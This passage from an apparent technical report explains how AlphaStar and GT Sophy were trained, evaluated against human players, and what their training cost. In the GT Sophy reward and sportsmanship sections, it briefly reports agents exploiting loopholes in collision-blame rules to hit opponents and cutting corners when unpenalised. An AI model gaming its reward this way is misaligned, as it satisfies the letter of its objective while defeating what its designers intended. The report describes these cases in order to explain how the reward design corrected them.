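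The reduced experiment in which an agent without human data scored 149 Elo also tested these steps separately. Imitation alone reached 936, and adding reinforcement learning raised this only to 1,020. Adding the penalty for drifting away from human play raised the score to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. Most of the improvement over imitation therefore came from keeping the agent close to human strategies during training, probably because it would otherwise have dropped any strategy that did not quickly lead to wins.

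AlphaStar used an actor-critic method that learned from stored games, and it used each piece of play twice. This requires some care, since an older version of the agent may have played those games. A method called V-trace corrects for the difference by weighting each step with the ratio

ρ = min( new probability of the action / old probability, 1 )

The weights multiply from step to step, so if the ratio is 0.8 at each step, an event twenty steps later counts for only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of its full weight. In StarCraft II the ratio can fall even when nothing important has changed, because sending one worker instead of the one beside it counts as a different action. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used V-trace to update the policy but left out the correction when updating the value function.

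They also added a new rule, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), for learning from games that contain both good and bad play. Suppose an agent in an even position, with a value of 0, launches an attack that raises the value to 0.4. It then blunders and loses the game. The final result of −1 would count against the attack as well as the blunder. UPGO computes the return G differently:

Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if the next action is at least as good as the agent's average, and otherwise Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)

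Because the next action was a blunder, the calculation stops there and uses the estimated value of 0.4. The attack gets credit for an improvement of 0.4, so training makes the attack more likely.

In tests against a fixed set of opponents, V-trace alone won 49% of games. Leaving the correction out of the value function raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%. Letting the critic see the opponent's side of the game during training had an even larger effect. Without that information, the win rate was 22%. The finished agent plays without the critic, so this gave it no unfair view of its opponent.

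### Why self-play can go in circles

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement of the final version, uses three Protoss units to illustrate the cycling problem of self-play. Immortals beat stalkers, stalkers beat void rays, and void rays beat immortals because they fly and immortals cannot shoot at aircraft. An agent that trains only against its latest self may switch from stalkers to immortals to void rays and then back to stalkers, even though each switch helps it win more often against its current opponent.

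The classic remedy for forgetting is fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays all its past versions equally often. If it has forgotten how to beat stalkers, it will keep losing to the past versions that rely on them until it relearns. But an agent with hundreds of past versions beats most of them almost every time and learns little from those games.

DeepMind's version, prioritized fictitious self-play, chooses opponents according to how much trouble they cause. Agent A meets opponent B with probability

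P(B) = f( P[A beats B] ) / Σ f( P[A beats C] )

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The usual choice for f is (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is A's chance of winning and a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. The alternative, x(1 − x), favours opponents of about A's own strength. Here are the results for three invented opponents, with p set to 2:

| Opponent | A's win rate | Equal chances | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
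|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old stalker player | 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| Recent copy of A | 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| Void ray specialist | 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

For the first opponent, f is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The other two values are 0.25 and 0.64, which brings the sum to 0.90, so the void ray specialist gets 0.64 / 0.90, or 71% of the games. If A then learns to beat the specialist, that share falls. The (1 − x)² rule pushes A to beat every opponent. If all opponents were equally likely to be chosen, A could keep losing to one among hundreds and still have an excellent average win rate. An agent that loses nearly all its games learns little from more losses, so DeepMind used the x(1 − x) rule for such agents.

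### Main agents and exploiters

Choosing old opponents carefully helps only if the league includes the important strategies, so DeepMind filled it with three kinds of agent.

DeepMind's aim was to strengthen the three main agents, one per race. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all past players in the league, chosen by the formula above. The other 15% were against opponents they had once beaten but no longer could, and against past main exploiters. Every two billion steps, DeepMind added a frozen copy of each main agent to the league.

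Three main exploiters, again one per race, trained only to beat the current main agents. An exploiter could succeed with a crude early attack that any other opponent would stop, as long as the main agents could not. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, a copy joined the league. The exploiter then went back to the imitation agent's parameters to look for another weakness. If an exploiter was winning less than 20% of its games, it spent half its time playing older, easier versions of the main agents.

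Six league exploiters, two per race, trained to find strategies that no player in the league could counter. They played against past players of every kind. Each time an exploiter added a copy of itself to the league, it had a one-in-four chance of being reset to its imitation-trained parameters. By the end, the league held almost 900 players.

DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by attacking the player's weaknesses. The exploiters found many narrow strategies. Across the whole league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, with each player in the cycle beating the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents usually beat older ones, so their training had largely stopped cycling between strategies.

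The reduced experiments help separate the effects of these training methods. Plain self-play produced a surprisingly strong agent, with an Elo of 1,519 against 1,540 for the mixture of self-play and prioritized opponents. But the self-play agent forgot more, winning an average of 46% of games against its most difficult past version, compared with 71% for the agent trained with the mixture. Playing all past versions equally often protected against forgetting almost as well, at 69%, but the agent's Elo was only 1,143.

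Adding main exploiters to a league of main agents raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. DeepMind also compared whole leagues, each represented by the mix of its players that was hardest to exploit. The league of main agents alone scored 6%, compared with 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Larger leagues train more agents, so some of the gain may have come from additional computing. The experiments ran for only ten billion steps. A learner in the full league processed about 50,000 steps a second, and at that pace would have processed some 190 billion over 44 days.

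### The machines behind the league

DeepMind ran a separate training system for each of the twelve agents. Each system ran 16,000 matches at once on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores each. Sixteen tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, computed the agent's actions, and sixteen more updated its parameters. The whole league used 384 TPUs and about 50,000 processor cores for 44 days, running 192,000 matches at once. Three quarters of this hardware went to exploiters, which never played on Battle.net.

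Playing a match took far less computing power than training. Only 55 million of the network's 139 million parameters were needed after training, and each agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card. A player with a good gaming computer could have run AlphaStar, though the same card would also have had to draw the game.

### The matches against TLO and MaNa

DeepMind first presented AlphaStar publicly on January 24, 2019, and revealed that an earlier version had secretly beaten two professionals in December 2018. It won 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and then 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players. This version could only play Protoss against Protoss, so TLO, who specialised in Zerg, had to play Protoss instead.

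DeepMind said that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than through its speed or its view of the game. It reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and that its average delay between an observation and an action was 350 milliseconds. Five days later, DeepMind added a note explaining that keys that rapidly repeat a command had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's effective speed sometimes exceeded both players' in short bursts.

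Those bursts mattered because a few seconds of precise control can decide a StarCraft II battle. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the recordings. In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, MaNa had the higher peak, with 615 actions a minute over five seconds to AlphaStar's 495. But he reached it early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, giving precise orders to individual units.

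Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's games against MaNa with fifteen recordings of professionals playing each other. The professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450 after excluding repeated clicks and orders to buildings. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat fourteen times, and more than 500 six times. Korzekwa judged which moments counted as combat, and he admits he is not an expert player, but the gap is large enough to make DeepMind's explanation of MaNa's five defeats hard to accept.

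AlphaStar also had the advantage of receiving information about every visible unit on the map at once, as OpenAI Five did, without having to move a camera. This made it much easier to fight in several places at the same time, which AlphaStar did very effectively against MaNa.

In a live match on the day of the announcement, MaNa beat a prototype of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. He repeatedly flew a transport with a few units in and out of AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar's whole army marched back and forth in response. The prototype had trained for only seven days, so the camera may not have caused the loss. On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, agents that had to move a camera were rated above 7,000, almost as high as those that did not. But those ratings came mainly from games against other agents, and no version of AlphaStar later reached that level against people.

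Canaan and colleagues cite a defence of the early version by a writer named Huang, who argues that if the research is meant to solve practical problems, an agent should discover and use its own advantages. That argument is reasonable for a warehouse robot. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether AlphaStar outthought MaNa, or to a studio whose players would feel cheated by an opponent that can do things they physically cannot.

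### Tighter limits and a blind test

DeepMind changed the match conditions before it tested AlphaStar against public players. The agents now saw full details only inside a camera view, and they could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. One action could combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. Computing and communication added a delay of about 110 milliseconds, and the agents waited a further 370 milliseconds on average between observations of the game.

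These limits made AlphaStar slower than the people it played. By the game's count, it averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on its race, while they averaged 234 to 317. The camera also lowered the win rate of imitation agents against the Elite bot, from 96% to 87% in one test.

The speed limit seems to have helped. In the reduced experiments, an agent with no limit reached an Elo of 1,392, while one with the normal limit reached 1,540. Halving the permitted speed barely changed the result, to 1,536. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted agent may spend its training perfecting fast control of units instead of trying different strategies. This is encouraging for studios, because holding an opponent to human speed need not make it weaker.

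Even with the limits, AlphaStar never misclicked, could select any group of units anywhere on the map, and received some details directly that a person has to remember or infer. TLO, who helped set the limits, said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman". He co-authored the paper, so his approval was not independent, though MaNa also welcomed the new limits.

From July 2019, players on Blizzard's European server could agree to face AlphaStar without being told which games were against it. DeepMind tested the agents after imitation, after 27 days in the league and after all 44 days. The 27-day agents reached the top 0.5% of players before people identified them. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Korzekwa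 adds that the suspicious accounts never used control groups, the shortcuts that every strong human player uses to select units. For the final test, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts.

The final agents played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. These ratings placed them in Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and above 99.8% of the server's roughly 90,000 ranked players.

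| | December 2018 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| View of the game | All visible units at once | Camera |
| Time in the league | Up to 14 days | 44 days |
| TPUs per agent | 16 | 32 |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Ranked players on Battle.net |
| Games won | 10 of 10 | 61 of 90 |

Blizzard had changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test. DeepMind had the agents play only on the four maps that were in both sets, rather than retrain them for the new ones. A studio that sells the game could not avoid its own new maps this way.

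### Whether AlphaStar was superhuman

Experts disagreed about how strong AlphaStar was. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to "essentially be superhuman" at the game so soon. Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft agents at Memorial University of Newfoundland, said in the same article that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

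The ratings support Churchill. An agent ranked above 99.8% of 90,000 players could still have up to 180 people ahead of it on a single server. To check its rating method, DeepMind calculated TLO's rating from his 200 most recent games and got 6,334, which was higher than the ratings of all three agents. The top human ratings are typically around 7,000, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025).

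Blizzard's rating model turns such differences into chances of winning:

P(win) ≈ Φ( (own rating − opponent's rating) / 568 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, TLO would win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. A player rated 7,000 would win about 90% against the Protoss agent. Thirty games leave each agent's rating uncertain by roughly 130 points in either direction, so TLO's small lead over the Protoss agent means little. The distance to the best players is much larger than that.

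The final AlphaStar is therefore accurately described as Grandmaster level, as in the paper's title, but not as "superhuman" if that means better than the best people. The December version has a slightly stronger claim to being superhuman, because it won all ten of its games against professionals, and a timeline by Korzekwa (2020) dates superhuman StarCraft play to 2018. But neither of its opponents was the world's best player, and it had advantages in speed and vision that DeepMind later removed.

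The ratings are also weak evidence of how AlphaStar would fare against someone who had studied it. Vinyals and colleagues state that their test did not measure how far people could exploit the agents in repeated play. Opponents on Battle.net did not know they were facing AlphaStar and had little chance to try the same idea twice. Even TLO and MaNa had faced a different agent in each game, so a weakness they found in one agent might have been absent from the next.

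There are signs that AlphaStar had weaknesses an opponent could have found and exploited over repeated games. Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, one of Britain's top three professionals, told the BBC about a game that AlphaStar lost because it failed to adapt to an army made up entirely of aircraft (the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*). Korzekwa saw suspected AlphaStar accounts trap themselves behind their own buildings and stick with tactics that were clearly failing. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft II agent, analyzes all the recordings that DeepMind released. In every one of these games against another Zerg player, AlphaStar's Zerg agent built its army from the same four types of unit (roaches, zerglings, ravagers and queens), so anyone who expected to face it again could have prepared for them.

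## How did GT Sophy outrace champion Gran Turismo drivers?

GT Sophy learned to race by trial and error on 21 PlayStation 4 consoles and a single graphics chip, in runs of seven to twelve days. Sony AI built it with Polyphony Digital, the developer of Gran Turismo. In October 2021 it beat a team of four of the world's best players, after losing to them in July. It needed much less hardware than AlphaStar, which used a league of twelve agents and 384 TPUs, because driving is a narrower problem than StarCraft II and GT Sophy's algorithm could reuse old experience. The harder work was preparing the agent for situations that rarely come up in a race and teaching it an etiquette that human judges apply case by case.

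### What the agent received and controlled

Gran Turismo Sport, the version of the game that Sony AI used, ran only on the PlayStation 4, so GT Sophy ran on a separate computer that communicated with the console over a network cable. The agent received the state of the race ten times a second and returned two numbers between −1 and 1. One set the steering, and the other set the throttle if positive or the brake if negative. Wurman and colleagues tried rates from 5 to 60 decisions a second and found no substantial benefit above 10. Expert human players also change gear and adjust the traction control, but the agent could do neither.

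Like OpenAI Five, GT Sophy received data instead of the picture on the screen. The data described the track ahead with 60 points along the centre line and 60 along each edge, spaced to cover the next six seconds of driving. That is about 330 metres at 200 kilometres an hour, and less at lower speeds. The data also included the car's speed, rotation and acceleration, and the load and slip of each tyre.

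GT Sophy's developers tried several ways of describing the other cars to the agent. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) recounts an early version that measured distances along rays spreading out from the car. A rival could disappear between two rays, and distance alone did not show whether a rival was braking. The team then divided the space around the car into cells, but two rivals in one cell counted as one, and a small movement across a boundary could change the agent's output abruptly. The final version used two lists, one of cars ahead and one of cars behind, each sorted from nearest to farthest. Each entry held a car's relative position, velocity and acceleration.

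### Soft actor-critic and the distribution of returns

The algorithm is a variant of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the off-policy method that EA later chose for its football goalkeeper. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, define its aim as finding the policy π that maximises

Σ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H( π(·|sₜ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s. H is the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its choice is. A driver who might brake anywhere within a ten-metre stretch has higher entropy than one who always brakes at the same spot. The temperature α weights the entropy bonus, and GT Sophy used 0.01. The bonus keeps the agent trying slightly different braking points, one of which may be faster. It also keeps the agent using both lines past a slower car if they look equally good.

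SAC can learn from old driving because its critic estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after a particular action in a particular situation. A stored step records that the car was in situation s, did a, received r and ended up in s′. The physics of the car do not depend on which version of the policy was driving, so the record stays useful. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ[ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

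where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in s′. Only that part depends on the policy, and the computer can work it out afresh whenever it takes the step from the buffer. PPO has no such option, which is why OpenAI had to keep producing new games. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, reports better results than PPO and other leading algorithms of the time.

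Sony AI's variant, quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC), changes the critic in two ways. One is to predict the distribution of returns, where an ordinary critic predicts only the average. Suppose an overtaking move has an 80% chance of a return of 10 and a 20% chance of ending in a spin, for a return of −20. The average is 4, so an ordinary critic rates the move the same as staying behind for a certain return of 4. QR-SAC predicts 32 values, each representing an equal share of the probability. For the overtaking move, six of them would lie near −20 and the other 26 near 10.

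Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, showed how to train such a critic. Each of the values has a target level τ, and its error is

ρ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (τ − 1)u if u < 0

where u is the observed return minus the prediction. With τ = 0.9, predicting one point too low costs 0.9 and predicting one point too high costs only 0.1. The prediction therefore rises until about 90% of returns fall below it. GT Sophy used a smoothed version of this rule. It still chose actions by their average, so the extra detail did not make it any more cautious, but it gave the critic a better account of how a race can turn out. In a test on the Lago Maggiore track, the agent was not faster than the best human without it.

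The other change concerns how far the critic looks before it relies on its own estimate. The final version of GT Sophy added up seven real rewards first:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁶r₆ + γ⁷[ Z(s₇, a′) − α log π(a′|s₇) ]

Here Z is one of the 32 predicted values. Suppose a car turns in badly and runs off the track 3.5 seconds later, which is 35 steps. With one-step targets, the effect of leaving the track has to pass back through 35 rounds of estimates to reach the steering mistake, while seven-step targets reduce this to five. But the seven stored actions came from an older policy, which might have driven differently. AlphaStar corrected for this mismatch with V-trace. Wurman and colleagues left it uncorrected, and lap times were still much better than with one-step targets.

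### Rewards for speed, passing and clean driving

Most of the reward came from progress along the track. The other terms discouraged the agent from gaining progress in ways the rules forbid, or encouraged it to race rather than just drive fast.

| Reward term | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line since the last step, or nothing while off course |
| Passing | Metres gained on each rival between 20 metres behind and 40 metres ahead, negative if the rival gains |
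| Leaving the course | Penalty for time off course, multiplied by speed squared (by speed alone at Sarthe) |
| Touching a wall | Penalty for time in contact, multiplied by speed squared |
| Tyre slip | Penalty when tyres slide away from the direction they point (not at Sarthe) |
| Any collision | Fixed penalty, whoever was at fault |
| Rear-end collision | Penalty proportional to the squared difference in speed |
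| Unsporting collision | Extra fixed penalty for contact that was probably the agent's fault (Sarthe only) |

Without the passing reward, an agent behind a fast rival learned to follow it and collect rewards for progress without risking a crash. Wurman and colleagues measured the effect in four-against-four races, where 19.5 points is a draw. The normal agent averaged 19.7 points against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, and an agent trained without the passing reward averaged 14.9.

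On Maggiore, removing the penalty for leaving the course lowered the share of laps within the track limits from 98% to 90% and also made the laps 0.6 seconds slower. At Sarthe, the track of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, an agent without the penalty gained time by cutting corners, but the game would have given it 28 seconds of penalties, according to Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022).

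People tuned the weights of these terms by hand, separately for each track. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the current reward function as the product of years of design. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write candidate reward functions from a short description of the goal. They trained an agent on each, and a second model compared videos of the agents and picked the best. After several rounds, with occasional written comments from a person, the system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy. The test covered only one car on one track, but it suggests that much of this tuning no longer needs an expert.

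### Why some situations had to be staged

Self-play worked less well in racing than in Dota 2. A human driver entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has raced only against copies of itself has not learned to handle this, so it runs into the car in front and receives a penalty. In chess, by contrast, a player is never penalized for an opponent's weak move. To address this problem in racing, Sony AI trained GT Sophy against a mix of selected older agents and the game's slower built-in AI.

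GT Sophy's training also faced what Wurman and colleagues call the exposure problem, in which an agent can learn some skills only if its opponents happen to put it in the right position. In a slingshot pass, a driver follows closely in the slipstream of the car ahead, where there is less air resistance, then uses the extra speed to pull out and overtake. The agent can practice this only when a rival is at the right distance on a long straight, which may happen a few times in a race or never. If that rival always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human who drives on the left will block it.

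A retired competitive driver helped the team identify the situations that decide races on each track. The team then built these situations into training, randomly varying positions, speeds and opponents. The agent practised race starts from every place on the grid, crowded corners, and slipstream passes on both sides, in which a simple control program kept the rival on a chosen line. Other exercises put the agent on the track alone or with one, two, three or seven cars nearby. When an agent lost control in a test at Sarthe, the system saved the moment just before and used it as a starting point for more practice.

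Sony AI ran all the exercises throughout training, a method it calls mixed-scenario training. But the agent still forgot skills when a training batch happened to contain too few examples of one exercise. To solve this, Sony AI split the replay buffer into eight to ten tables, one for each kind of exercise, and drew a fixed share of every batch from each. *How to Train Your Race Car* (Sony AI, 2022) reports that this made performance much steadier. In the four-against-four test, removing the slipstream exercises lowered the average score from 19.7 to 18.6, and also merging the tables lowered it to 16.7.

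EA's staged corner kicks, described earlier, address the same problem. This is encouraging for studios, because a game's designers usually know which situations matter in it.

### Ten consoles, 200 cars and one graphics chip

Training for time trials, in which a car drives alone against the clock, took about eight days with ten consoles. One Nvidia V100 graphics chip, or half of a newer A100, updated the networks. Training for races took seven to twelve days with 21 consoles and the same kind of chip. In both cases, one console mainly tested the agent instead of collecting training data. Sony AI had access to more than a thousand consoles, so it could run many experiments at once.

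Nobody could speed up the game, so a minute of driving took a minute. Sony AI got around this by filling the track. Gran Turismo Sport allows 20 cars at once, and in time-trial training GT Sophy drove all of them, spaced around the course. The total of 45,000 driving hours that Wurman and colleagues report then works out as follows:

10 consoles × 20 cars = 200 driving hours per hour

45,000 ÷ 200 = 225 hours, or about 9.4 days

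If one of the ten consoles only ran tests, 45,000 hours of driving would take 250 hours, or 10.4 days. At ten decisions a second, that driving amounts to about 1.6 billion steps. Two hundred cars produce 2,000 steps a second, so they would fill the ten-million-step buffer used for the October races in about 83 minutes. Even with an off-policy algorithm, the agent therefore learned mostly from the last hour and a half of driving.

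OpenAI Five practised for 45,000 years and GT Sophy for 45,000 hours, or about five years. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently GT Sophy learned, because a driver repeats the same corners every two or three minutes and the effect of a mistake is usually clear within seconds. Still, one graphics chip and ten consoles could produce a top-level agent for a commercial game that runs only in real time, which matters to a studio.

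Training was also fairly reliable. Wurman and colleagues repeated the Maggiore run with 15 different random starting points. All 15 agents became superhuman in time trials, most within 10 days and the slowest in 25.

### Faster than any human lap

After an hour of training, GT Sophy could complete a lap, but slowly. After eight hours it matched the built-in AI, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the players in a public database of lap times. The remaining days of training took the last tenths of a second off its lap times. A studio that wants a fast but beatable opponent could have stopped after the first two days.

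On July 2, 2021, three of the world's top drivers each had 30 minutes to beat GT Sophy's time on one track. They could watch a transparent "ghost" of its car as they drove.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap (s) | GT Sophy's lap (s) | Difference (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 |
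| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 |

Gallo improved to 114.181 seconds after seeing GT Sophy's line through the corners. That is slightly faster than the agent's 200-lap average of 114.208 seconds, but slower than its best lap of 114.071. On the other two tracks, all 100 recorded GT Sophy laps beat the best human lap. These results are better evidence of superhuman performance than any of AlphaStar's, because the comparison covered thousands of players and the agent could repeat its times almost exactly.

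Faster reflexes probably explain little of GT Sophy's advantage. It responded within about 30 milliseconds, while professional athletes take 200 to 250. Wurman and colleagues retrained it on the Maggiore track with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three versions still achieved superhuman lap times. The researchers did not repeat the test in traffic, where quick reactions matter more.

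### A week to learn sportsmanship

Just over a week before the first races, some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital tried out the latest agents. The agents pushed cars out of the way and blocked anyone who attempted to pass. The drivers warned that judges would disqualify the agents from a real event. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Digital Trends about the same discovery, though he said it came two weeks before the races.

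In its earliest tests, Sony AI penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and the agents became timid. One trained with very large penalties pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everybody to pass and then drove on alone. To be fairer to the agent, the team next tried to penalise only the collisions that were its fault. It had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so it wrote rules by hand after talking to racing stewards. Every version had loopholes, and the agents found ways to hit opponents that the rules did not count.

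In the remaining days, the team returned to a small penalty for any contact and added larger ones for the clearest offences. Agents now gained less by exploiting a loophole in the rules about blame, because every collision brought a penalty. They did not become timid again, which Sony AI attributes to better driving in traffic and better practice opponents. A training run for racing took at least seven days, so the team had time for about one attempt. In the July races, the agents received two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans received one penalty.

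Later experiments at Sarthe showed that an agent's training opponents strongly affected how it raced. Sony AI trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them against the October version of GT Sophy. Agents trained only against the built-in AI were too aggressive. They caused many collisions and finished with middling scores, because the built-in cars behave too much alike to prepare agents for other drivers. Agents trained against reckless opponents learned to keep away from other cars and stopped being competitive. Agents trained against the normal mixture of opponents did best on both collisions and scores. Agents trained without collision penalties were also much more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards rejected them.

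This is a useful warning for studios, because the built-in AI is their cheapest training opponent. EA's goalkeeper did train against built-in strikers, but a goalkeeper has to give way much less than a racing driver does.

### Losing in July and winning in October

In each race, four copies of GT Sophy competed against the same four drivers: Takuma Miyazono, Tomoaki Yamanaka, Ryota Kokubun and Shotaro Ryu. First place earned 10 points and last place 1, and the final race, at Sarthe, counted double. In July, GT Sophy won the first two races and led 40–38. At Sarthe, the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh, and won the event 86–70.

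Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat to three faults. Each car used one policy for driving alone and another for traffic. One car switched between them in the middle of a corner, going faster than the second policy could handle, and spun. The agents also slowed down when a rival was 30 to 75 metres ahead, too far away to be a danger, because they had rarely practised at that distance. When Yamanaka passed one of them on the last lap, it braked and let him pull away. It had little experience of being passed because its training opponents had been too slow to retake a place they had lost.

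The team had 111 days before the rematch. It replaced the two policies with a single, deeper network, added exercises for catching up with distant cars, and trained stronger opponents. Choosing the final agent also took a lot of work, because agents saved at different points in training were good at different things. Automatic tests narrowed thousands of agents to a few, then a committee studied results and videos before test drivers raced the finalists.

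On October 21, GT Sophy took the first two places in all three races and won 104–52. At Sarthe one of its cars collided with a human driver in the first corners and fell to last place, then recovered to win. The overall margin looks a little larger than the racing alone would justify, because GT Sophy's faster qualifying laps had put its cars first, third, fifth and seventh on the grid. If nobody had changed places in any race, it would have won 88–68, so only 16 of its 104 points came from places gained during the races.

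### What GT Sophy could not do

The 2021 agent raced three cars on three tracks, and Sony AI trained it separately for each pairing of car and track. The method also worked on at least one other track, the 20.8-kilometre Nürburgring Nordschleife, where a newly trained agent beat the best human time by almost four seconds. A game with hundreds of cars would need something more general, which Sony AI later built for Gran Turismo 7.

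GT Sophy also had the exact position and speed of nearby cars, including those behind it, which a human driver has to find in the mirrors. But human drivers could see which way a rival's car was pointing, which the agent could not. They could also see the kerbs and the surface beyond the track limits, which the agent could detect only by driving over them.

GT Sophy's race strategy was weak. On a straight, it passed at the first opportunity, sometimes so early that the other driver could use the slipstream to pass it back. It fought to overtake cars that were about to serve a penalty, when it could have waited for them to slow down. The discount factor, 0.9896 per step, may be part of the reason. It makes a reward 6.6 seconds away count for half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 30 seconds away for about 4%. The agent can still learn to take a corner well with this discounting, but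 it has almost no reason to plan for the next lap.

Later agents can change their racing style on request. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen et al., 2026) kept QR-SAC and the divided replay buffer, and added a setting for aggressiveness and adjustable rewards for overtaking, defending, saving tyres and saving fuel. The agent receives the current settings as part of its observation and trains on many combinations, so a user can change its style without retraining it. For a game designer, this control over how an opponent races may be more useful than perfect strategy, although a person still has to decide when saving tyres is worth the lost time.

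The races were a small test. Pandemic travel restrictions limited the team to drivers from Japan, who raced each version of GT Sophy on only one day. As with AlphaStar, nobody found out how well strong players could do against the same agent after weeks of practice.

### Racing by camera

Sony AI has since helped train agents that drive by camera. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for time trials in Gran Turismo 7 that uses a camera view instead of GT Sophy's exact map of the track ahead. The agent received a 64-by-64-pixel colour image from the front of the car and measurements that a real car could make on board, such as speed and acceleration. On each of three tracks, it beat the best lap among more than 130,000 players.

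In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) extended the method to races, where the agent also had to drive without the exact positions of other cars. Traffic is harder because cars hide one another and soon leave the picture, so they gave the actor a recurrent memory. During training, the critic still received the exact track layout and the positions of other cars, which let it judge each action accurately. Like AlphaStar, the finished agent runs without the critic.

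Without the memory, the agent could not overtake any cars, and when the critic had only the camera and onboard measurements, the agent failed to win most of its races. The complete agent consistently won four-lap races from last place against 19 built-in cars. On a narrow Tokyo track, it won by a larger margin than a version of GT Sophy that had exact positions, probably because the camera showed which way other cars were pointing. At Sarthe, the agent spent more time in contact with other cars than a human champion did.

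That champion, Mikail Hizal, and the agent raced separately against the same built-in cars, and Lee and colleagues compared their winning margins. The agent had also trained only against built-in cars. The same arrangement had made GT Sophy too aggressive towards better drivers, so how their agent would behave in a race against people is unknown. Working without exact positions is a large step for a robot or a real car, but a game already has that data. A studio would use a camera mainly to limit the game's opponents to what a player can see.

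## What did the training cost in machines, money and people?

Renting the machines for the final training run would have cost roughly $5 million to $17 million for OpenAI Five, $1 million to $3 million for AlphaStar's TPUs, and a few hundred dollars for the graphics chip that trained one GT Sophy agent. These estimates use published machine counts and rental prices mostly from 2018 and 2019. Any of them could be several times too high or too low, but no plausible error would make GT Sophy's cost comparable to the other two.

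In the table, accelerators are the GPUs and TPUs that run and train the neural networks. The low prices are for machines that the cloud company can take back at any moment, and the high prices are ordinary hourly rates. EA's goalkeeper is included for comparison, and dashes mark missing figures.

| System | Accelerators | Machines running the game | Days | Operations | Estimated rental price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
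| OpenAI Five | 480 to 1,536 GPUs for learning, 500 to 1,440 for choosing actions | 80,000 to 172,800 processors | 180 | 6.7 × 10²² (learning only) | $5–17 million |
| Rerun | 512 GPUs for learning, 512 for choosing actions | 51,200 processors | About 55 | 1.3 × 10²² (learning only) | $1.0–3.3 million |
| AlphaStar | 384 TPU devices | About 50,400 processor cores | 44 | – | $1.0–3.2 million (TPUs only) |
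| GT Sophy, one racing agent | 1 GPU | 21 PlayStation 4 consoles | 7 to 12 | About 5 × 10¹⁸ (estimate, learning only) | $120–710 (GPU only) |
| EA's goalkeeper | – | One development machine with five copies of the game | – | – | – |

### What 770 petaflop/s-days leaves out

OpenAI's figure of 770 petaflop/s-days converts directly into operations:

770 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 86,400 seconds = 6.7 × 10²² operations

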